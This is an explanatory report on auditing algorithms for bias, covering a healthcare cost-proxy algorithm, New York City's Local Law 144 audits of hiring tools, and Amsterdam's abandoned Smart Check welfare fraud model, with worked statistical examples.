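The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its developer used cost as a proxy for need, which is hard to measure directly. But among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, lower trust in doctors, and problems with transport, work or childcare that make it hard to attend appointments. Patients who get less care cost less, so the algorithm ranked them as needing less.

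To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but a fair algorithm would probably not select 46.5% Black patients. The simulation only moved Black patients in, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff stayed out. It also used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance.

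### Why testing against cost could not reveal the bias

Suppose a programme has two places and four candidates. Each illness leads to $2,000 of spending for people in group A but $1,000 for people in group B, who find it harder to get treatment. An algorithm predicts everyone's costs perfectly.

| Patient | Group | Illnesses | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
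| 2 | A | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | B | 5 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | B | 4 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The algorithm picks patients 1 and 3. Patient 4 is sicker than patient 1 but gets no help. Yet the prediction error is zero for every patient, so accuracy, recall and AUC for finding the patients with the highest costs are perfect in both groups. More test data or a better model would not help, because there are no errors to fix. The impact ratio is also 1, because the algorithm selects half of each group. The problem is visible only after someone adds the column for illnesses.

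The real algorithm's results followed the same pattern. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. Black patients also made up 17.7% of those selected but 11.9% of the sample, an impact ratio of about 1.6. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would have found no sign of discrimination against them, and might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

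Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up, 26.7% were. The illness model was less useful for controlling spending, since its top-ranked patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. Otherwise the models predicted each other's targets similarly well, so a developer comparing their scores would have had little reason to worry about which one to choose.

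### Questioning the target with clinicians

The audit step that would have caught this fault starts before anyone trains or buys a model. The data team asks the doctors and nurses running the programme who it is meant to help, and how two equally sick people could have different values for the proposed target. A nurse could explain, for example, that some sick patients have low medical bills because they cannot get time off work for appointments.

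The team then checks the answer with data by comparing health across groups of patients with similar risk scores, using a measure other than the target. If one group has, say, 10% more chronic illnesses than another at the same score, the programme's medical director must approve a different target before the algorithm goes into use. The real gap at the 97th percentile was 26%. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Laboratory results are a useful second check, though they also miss people who never come in.

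Asking doctors to review the algorithm's choices one patient at a time is a poor substitute. The hospital's doctors already did this, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients predicted to have the most illnesses within each score band would have given 26.9%.

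The developer had sensible reasons for using cost. Care-management programmes exist partly to reduce spending, insurers record costs in detail, and sicker people generally cost more to treat. A hospital that said it wanted to find its most expensive patients could defend using the algorithm, but it could not then call the result a list of the patients in greatest need.

### US disclosure rules and their status in 2026

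Since these studies, US regulators have required some developers to tell hospitals more about their algorithms. The health department's technology office, now called ASTP/ONC, certifies the record-keeping software used at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Its HTI-1 rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply with the provisions on algorithms from the end of that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Developers who supply predictive tools with certified software must disclose how they developed, trained and validated those tools. The health department hoped this would let clinicians judge a tool's fairness, validity and safety for themselves.

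The office now wants to drop these "model card" requirements. It published the proposal, HTI-5, in December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In August 2026 ASTP/ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposed rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their existing disclosures until the rule is final.

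Disclosure would have helped most with the sepsis model. A hospital that knew Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and its onset as the time a clinician intervened, could have seen that an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 was little evidence that the model gave early warning. The hospital would still have needed to test how well the model worked on its own patients.

The care-management algorithm is a harder case for disclosure. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the duty as applying to tools that developers supply as part of certified software, so an algorithm that a hospital buys separately may fall outside it. The Society of Actuaries had already publicly compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so hospitals could have known what the algorithm predicted without the disclosure duty. They also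 needed someone to ask whether cost was a good measure of need.

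## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a test, whereas US rules for hospital software require developers to disclose how they validated a tool but let them choose the tests. An employer that uses certain software to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023.

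### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give each candidate a score, ranking, category or recommendation. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this definition in two ways. First, a computer must have worked out at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a checklist that a recruiter wrote by hand does not count. Second, the employer must rely heavily on the output, either by considering nothing else, by giving it more weight than any other factor, or by using it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's judgment.

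The second condition depends on how the employer uses the software, so the same program can need an audit at one company and not at another. For example, an audit is required if an employer gives the program's score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and past experience, but not if it gives each of the three a third. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and a small change to the weights can take them outside it.

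The law covers tools that only pick people for interview, even if a manager makes the final choice. Its duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that build most of these tools, although those companies usually hold the data an auditor needs.

### How the auditor calculates the ratios

For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates

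selection rate = candidates selected from a group / all candidates in that group

and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Many tools only give scores, so for these the auditor uses

scoring rate = candidates in a group who score above the overall median / all candidates in that group

and again divides by the highest group's rate. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

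DCWP gives the example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The table shows some of the groups, with the number of applicants who scored above the median calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 18 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
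| Asian | 24 | 10 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 12 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 12 | 7 | 58.3% | 0.78 |
| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The ratio for women as a whole is above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but Asian women score above the median only a third as often as Hispanic men. An auditor who looked at sex and race separately would have missed the size of that gap. But the example includes only 12 Asian women. If each had an even chance of scoring above the median, three or fewer would do so about 7% of the time. With 14 combinations in the full table, one result this low would not be surprising.

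An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and rate. Because the limit is a percentage, it works badly for both small and large samples. In the example, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must include them, and three of them score above the median. If the fourth did too, their rate would rise to 100% and the ratio for Hispanic men would fall from 1 to 0.75. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

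DCWP's other example, for a tool that selects candidates, contains a mistake. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, and a ratio of 0.97. Another table lists Hispanic men and women separately, and they add up to 395 applicants and 172 selected. Only the second table's figures agree with the totals elsewhere, so the ratio should be 0.84. Readers of a published audit could start by checking that the columns add up.

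The scoring formula has a more serious weakness. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of the AI auditing company Holistic AI argue that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences in scores away from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview, yet the impact ratio is 1. An auditor who knew the employer's real cut-off could avoid this by calculating selection rates at that point.

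### Who may audit, and with what data

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule does not require auditors to have a licence or any particular training. Employers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor known for being strict could lose business.

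The audit must use records of real candidates unless there are too few for a statistically significant result. The auditor may then use test data, and the summary must explain where that data came from. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records and share an audit. This helps small companies, but a firm that contributes 200 applicants to a pool of 20,000 will publish ratios that mostly reflect other employers' hiring.

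Local Law 144 therefore specifies far more than the intelligence agencies' framework did, including the calculation, the data and who does the audit. It still leaves a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule does not settle whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence.

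### What the required audit leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The employer in the "culture fit" example could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using its tool, though other laws might make that unwise.

The audit also does not check whether the tool can identify good employees. A program that picked applicants at random from a large pool would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless to the employer. The audit does not collect the validation evidence that the 1978 federal guidelines required in cases of adverse impact, so a tool can be audited without anyone showing that people with high "culture fit" scores do better work.

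Local Law 144 also doesn't require bias audits to cover age or disability, only sex, race and ethnicity. In the EEOC's first settlement of an algorithmic hiring bias case, in 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over a system that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit under the law would not have compared those applicants with younger ones. The system might not have needed an audit at all if a person had written the age limit into the software by hand.

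Impact ratios also ignore people who never applied. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give the example of an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Its impact ratio is 1, although something has clearly discouraged women from applying or kept them from hearing about the job.

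The law doesn't require a security test either, so auditors need not check whether applicants can trick the tool or whether outsiders can access applicants' personal data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that go beyond the minimum by adding sections on governance and risk assessment, because the calculations alone cannot show how a biased tool affects people. But an employer can satisfy the law with a cheaper audit that includes only the ratios.

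### Few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices on employers' websites, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

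These numbers are low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. They list seven possible explanations:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
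- It has an audit but has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these are lawful. An employer that emails its notices may be following the rule exactly, but one that uses the tool and hides its audit is in breach. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect shops and warehouses.

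Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, only nine of 386, were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. The published results could be consistent with this, because the 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, or about 30 each, and a tool violates the rule if even one of its ratios is too low. But several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which suggests that employers are keeping the worst results to themselves.

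Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, one violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 could help the plaintiffs in such a lawsuit. Even a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee the employer protection, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against publishing.

### The state's audit of the city

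The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies, which it identified through publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP found one problem among these companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material.

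The possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted their results. Nobody has established how many were real. All 32 companies in the review had published an audit, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers. The review could not show how many others should have published one but had not.

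DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit or the required notice. But applicants who receive no notice usually cannot know that software assessed them. Those who do know may still struggle to complain. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

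In June 2025 DCWP's commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency could have asked the city's technology office for help judging tools and audits, but according to DLA Piper it did not do so when deciding on possible violations.

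### What the city changed in 2026

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, review bias audits more carefully, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also did not commit to fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had done little to look for it.

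*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now.

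The duties appear unchanged. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the same annual audit, published summary and notice, and warned that enforcement could tighten quickly "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations". Law firms and auditing consultancies, such as Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI, benefit when companies expect stricter enforcement. But an agency with its own data analysts is better able to spot a bad audit than the agency Mayuga described.

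### Is the four-fifths rule a legal test?

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, but readers of the audits tend to treat a ratio of 0.8 as one. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have mistaken this rule of thumb for the law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

A court considers more than the ratio. The people suing must first show a statistical gap and link it to the employer's practice. The two sides may disagree about the right comparison, such as whether to judge a shortage of women firefighters in Brooklyn against the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Even if the gap is real, the employer can argue that its practice serves a genuine business need. The case may then depend on whether a less discriminatory practice would have worked as well.

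Watkins and colleagues say that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. But *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses the impact ratio because even minor gaps become statistically significant when there are thousands of applicants. Two invented employers show the difference.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap this large without real bias |
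|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.60 | About 1 in 3 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | About 1 in 200 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its result could easily be due to chance. The large employer passes, although its gap of two percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance and leaves about 200 women without a place. An auditor should report both figures.

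Practitioners such as Hall, whose firm applied the four-fifths rule to a deepfake detector, like it because it is simple and familiar. The toolkit *fairmodels* (2021) applies the 0.8 threshold to all its fairness measures by default and calls the rule "a good guideline to adhere to", though it tells users to consider whether their case needs something different. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method for examining individual hiring decisions, but still presents it as compatible with the four-fifths rule.

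Watkins and colleagues are right about the law, and their case is stronger now that the EEOC has voted to rescind the guidelines containing the rule. The ratio is still worth calculating first because it is simple. An employer could go further by having the auditor compare groups at the cut-off the employer actually uses, include applicants over 40, and add a significance test. If a ratio fell below 0.8 or a gap was significant at the 5% level, the head of hiring and a lawyer would have to decide in writing whether the tool's link to job performance justified keeping it, and whether a fairer tool could replace it. Disability bias would still be difficult to test for because many applicants do not disclose a disability.

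### Different tools, different verdicts

Prescribing a formula prevents employers from choosing whichever test makes them look best. Galdon Clavell and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by applying several methods to the Adult Census Income dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared its results for White and non-White people using New York's ratio and the public demonstrations of two free toolkits, Aequitas and IBM's AIF360.

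| Method | What it compares | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Difference in the share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 7.2 points | No bias |
| AIF360 | Ratio of those shares | 1.56 | Bias |
| AIF360 | Difference in recall | 1.2 points | No bias |
| Aequitas | Ratio of those shares | 0.64 | Fail |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false positive rates | 0.70 | Fail |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false negative rates | 1.03 | Pass |
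| New York | Impact ratio on a separate part of the data | 0.61 | Bias |

The first two rows have opposite results even though they use the same two numbers. A difference of 7.2 points and a ratio of 1.56 imply that the model predicted a high income for about 20% of White people and 13% of non-White people. AIF360's demonstration accepts a gap of that size when it subtracts one share from the other but not when it divides them. Aequitas divides them the other way round, so its ratio is 0.64 (1 / 1.56).

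The New York verdict is the researchers' own, since the law has no pass mark. Their paper also gives a New York ratio of 0.369 for race on the training data, which looks like a mistake because the same calculation gives 0.64 in both toolkits. Two of the researchers work for Eticas, an auditing company whose method the paper promotes. That method also compares the data with the general population. On this dataset, it showed that White people and men were over-represented and that the original labels were even more unequal than the model's predictions. None of the other methods tested for either problem.

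### Legal exposure beyond the ratios

An employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 and still break discrimination law. In April 2024, the Department of Justice, the EEOC and other federal agencies said in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that existing laws apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. Their list of possible causes of discrimination included skewed data, opaque models, and developers who did not understand where customers would use a tool, none of which a high accuracy score would rule out.

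The federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give them low priority. In a June 2026 memo, the federal government argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The EEOC's vote on the guidelines followed in December. An employer is now less likely to face a federal investigation over a low impact ratio, but applicants can still sue.

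Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have violated civil rights law if they use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and the state has banned the use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Connecticut will require employers to tell people about automated tools from October 2027. The Washington Legal Foundation explains that using such a tool will not be a defence against a discrimination claim in Connecticut, but that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas in New York a bad published result mainly creates a risk for them.

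Lawsuits are also testing whether the companies that sell hiring tools can be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In 2025, a federal judge allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Mills described the case in October 2026 as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. The audits New York requires would help little with the age claim because they contain no figures on age.

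Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether a company that scores job applicants must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background and credit reports. If it must, a vendor could be liable for failing to make the required disclosures even if its scores were accurate and every impact ratio was exactly 1.

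## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than New York requires employers to test a hiring tool, and still abandoned it. The city designed the model to flag benefit applications that might contain serious mistakes for investigators to examine more closely. Officials ran bias tests, hired consultants and asked benefit recipients for their views, so the project is a good test of whether following the usual advice on responsible AI is enough.

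Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the newsroom investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city handed over its code and models, but European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, outsiders rarely get this much access. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of AI systems in government use are comparatively rare.

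### What the city wanted

Dutch authorities had a bad record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most of those accused were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from the joint investigation, explains how Amsterdam handles welfare applications. A caseworker screens each one and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

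Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the money. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

### A readable model and doubtful labels

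The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

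A readable model can still learn from bad data. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of someone who once had too much money to qualify for benefits but now has little enough to qualify. An algorithm will assess this person incorrectly if the municipality has not updated its records.

The labels were a bigger problem. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had used their own judgment to decide which cases were "investigation worthy". If staff had been too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn to do the same. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned of this.

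The past cases the model learned from were also unlike ordinary applications, because they mostly involved people whom somebody already suspected. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

### Four measures of the same bias

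Before testing for bias, the city had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags / everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags / everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags / people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
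| False discovery rate | Wrong flags / all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against people without Dutch nationality on three measures, but against Dutch people on the false discovery rate. The figures imply different base rates, with about 47% of applications from Dutch people and 60% of those from others being worth investigating, according to the labels.

Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ, as with the COMPAS risk scores, and a formula shows by how much. Take a group with base rate b. The model correctly flags a share of the group equal to recall × b. For each correct flag, it makes FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the share with nothing to investigate, 1 − b, gives

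false positive rate = recall × b / (1 − b) × FDR / (1 − FDR).

If the model had the same recall and the same false discovery rate for both groups, the false positive rate would still be about 1.7 times as high for people without Dutch nationality. This is because b / (1 − b) would still differ, at 0.89 for people with Dutch nationality and 1.48 for those without.

Correcting a data error that causes extra false alarms in one group can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But in Amsterdam the gaps ran in opposite directions. People without Dutch nationality had a higher false positive rate than Dutch nationals and a lower false discovery rate. Removing wrong flags for them would lower both rates, narrowing the first gap but widening the second.

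The choice of measure depends on one's idea of fairness, according to Rathenau Instituut's *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022). Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This measure is also practical because the city only has to check the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged people had made mistakes.

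However, with base rates of 47% and 60%, equal false positive shares would still leave people without Dutch nationality who had done nothing wrong about 30% more likely to be flagged than Dutch people who had done nothing wrong. The difference nearly disappears when few people in either group have made a mistake, which is probably true of ordinary applicants.

### Bias in the first version

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Although its inputs excluded nationality and gender, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

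The team also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that the old process was neutral.

### How reweighting works

To remove the bias, the city used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose the past cases include 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and the city wants half of each group in the training data to be labeled worth investigating. For each combination of group and label, the weight is the number of cases the city wants divided by the number it has.

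| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Reweighting can help even when nationality isn't an input to the model. Suppose that 80 of the non-Western applicants and 20 of the Western ones have had several addresses, and that moving house has nothing to do with mistakes. Before reweighting, 56% of people with several addresses are worth investigating, compared with 44% of everyone else, so the model learns to treat several addresses as a warning sign. After reweighting, both figures are 50%, so using addresses as a stand-in for nationality no longer improves the model's predictions.

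These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, reweighting does not correct individual labels. If a caseworker wrongly marked a family as suspicious, that family's case stays in the data with the same wrong label and a smaller weight. If one group actually makes more mistakes, for instance because the forms are only in Dutch, reweighting removes a real difference from the training data.

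The method also protects only the groups that someone chooses to balance. Amsterdam corrected for nationality but not for gender or parenthood. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, were even worse off relative to them after the reweighting. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and other applicants also grew.

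Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The city could test for that combination of traits, as New York's auditors do for sex and race. But each further split, such as by neighbourhood, leaves fewer people in each group and makes bias harder to detect.

### Experts approved, recipients objected

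The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also completed several formal assessments, including one on human rights. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, lists further safeguards. Staff would check each flag before a full investigation, another employee would make the final decision, and training would discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

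The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, disagreed. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. After further meetings, they dropped age and used fewer inputs, so the council did influence the design. But in March 2022 it told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

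Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but this does not address the argument about proportionality. The city treated the council's advice as a list of faults to fix and continued without its support. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years.

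### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to the city and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences for the applicant.

The city had built Smart Check to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

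The city gives a more favourable account in its summary on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The summary contains no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports published the data behind its analysis, so the journalists' account is easier to check.

The city could not directly compare the model with its caseworkers because the model had replaced their first screening. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications, but the Algorithm Register describes employees checking cases after the model had flagged them, which is not an independent screening. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods over the same months.

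Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. De Koning's team could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, and wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Groot Wassink said continuing would have been very hard to justify. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the test results did not last

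Some of the extra flags probably came from a badly chosen cut-off. If half of all cases are worth investigating, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means that a case has a 56% chance of being worth investigating. If only 5% are, and nothing else differs, the same evidence implies a chance of about 6%. The drop in the pilot was evidently smaller than in this example, since the model's flags were right about as often as caseworkers' flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this problem but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

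A change in who applies can create a bias even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10% of applicants with one address and 30% of those with several. If half of the Dutch applicants and half of the others in the test data have several addresses, the model wrongly flags 20% of each group and passes the fairness test. If 70% of new Dutch applicants and 30% of other new applicants have several, it wrongly flags 24% of the Dutch and 16% of the others. Reweighting had balanced Amsterdam's historical cases, but new applicants could have a different mix of characteristics.

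The investigators who check the flags can also affect the result. A flag counts as wrong only if the investigator finds no problem, so investigators who were stricter with migrants would make the model's flags of migrants look more accurate.

Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. If each group had twice as many wrong flags, that would fall to about 3%. At the lower rate of wrong flags, the city would have needed roughly 6,000 applications to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

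De Koning's request for another year was therefore statistically reasonable, but the extra year would have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them. The city could have collected the data more safely by returning to its earlier method, in which experts checked the model's flags without consequences for the applicants.

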